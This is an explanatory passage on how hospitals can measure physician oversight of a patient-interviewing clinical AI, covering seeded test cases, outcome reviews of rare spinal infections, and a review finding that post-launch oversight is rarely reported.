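Seeded test cases measure the catch rate directly. The hospital inserts invented patients into the queue, each with a known error or missing question, and counts how many the physicians notice. It must make sure that no test case leads to a real order. If 20 physicians each review 40 notes a day and one note in 200 is a test, the hospital collects 100 tests in five weeks. If physicians catch 50 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

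Of these measures, seeded cases are the best suited to checking whether physicians notice missing questions, because the hospital knows what is missing. They also avoid a problem with many experiments, where frequent errors may make participants suspicious. But they include only the gaps that somebody thought of, and physicians may learn to recognise the invented patients. Physicians also can't phone an invented patient, so the exercise measures whether they notice a gap, but not what happens next.

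Finally, the hospital can review the cases of patients who turned out to have a serious disease and check whether the AI asked the right questions. This can find errors that both the AI and the physician missed, as counting interval cancers did in MASAI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine* suggests that existing peer review, in which physicians assess one another's cases, could cover the decisions that physicians and AI make together.

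Such reviews are slow, and serious diseases can be rare. At published rates, a hospital serving 500,000 people would see between one and 12 spinal infections a year, some in patients who never used the AI. Patients who go to another hospital may never appear in the count. Reviewers also know the outcome, which makes a question no one asked seem more obvious than it was. Hospitals could learn more by pooling their cases.

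### Oversight after launch

It is unclear how many hospitals do any of this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

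Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", but this evidence doesn't establish that. A study may leave out a hospital's safety committee because it is about the model's accuracy or was written before routine monitoring began. The sample is also small. Even if it were random and the reporting were complete, as many as 22% of all deployments could have formal oversight and a sample of 12 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. The review is good evidence that researchers rarely describe such oversight, which makes it hard for one hospital to copy another's methods.

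Even with more reporting, hospitals would still have to decide when to act on what they find. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, calls for research on which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a system when confirmed outcomes arrive late or seldom. Spinal abscesses are an extreme example of both problems. If a hospital waits for enough cases to prove that its AI interviews patients badly, many patients will have been harmed by then. It would do better to act on failed test cases and questions the AI didn't ask, which it can count within weeks.
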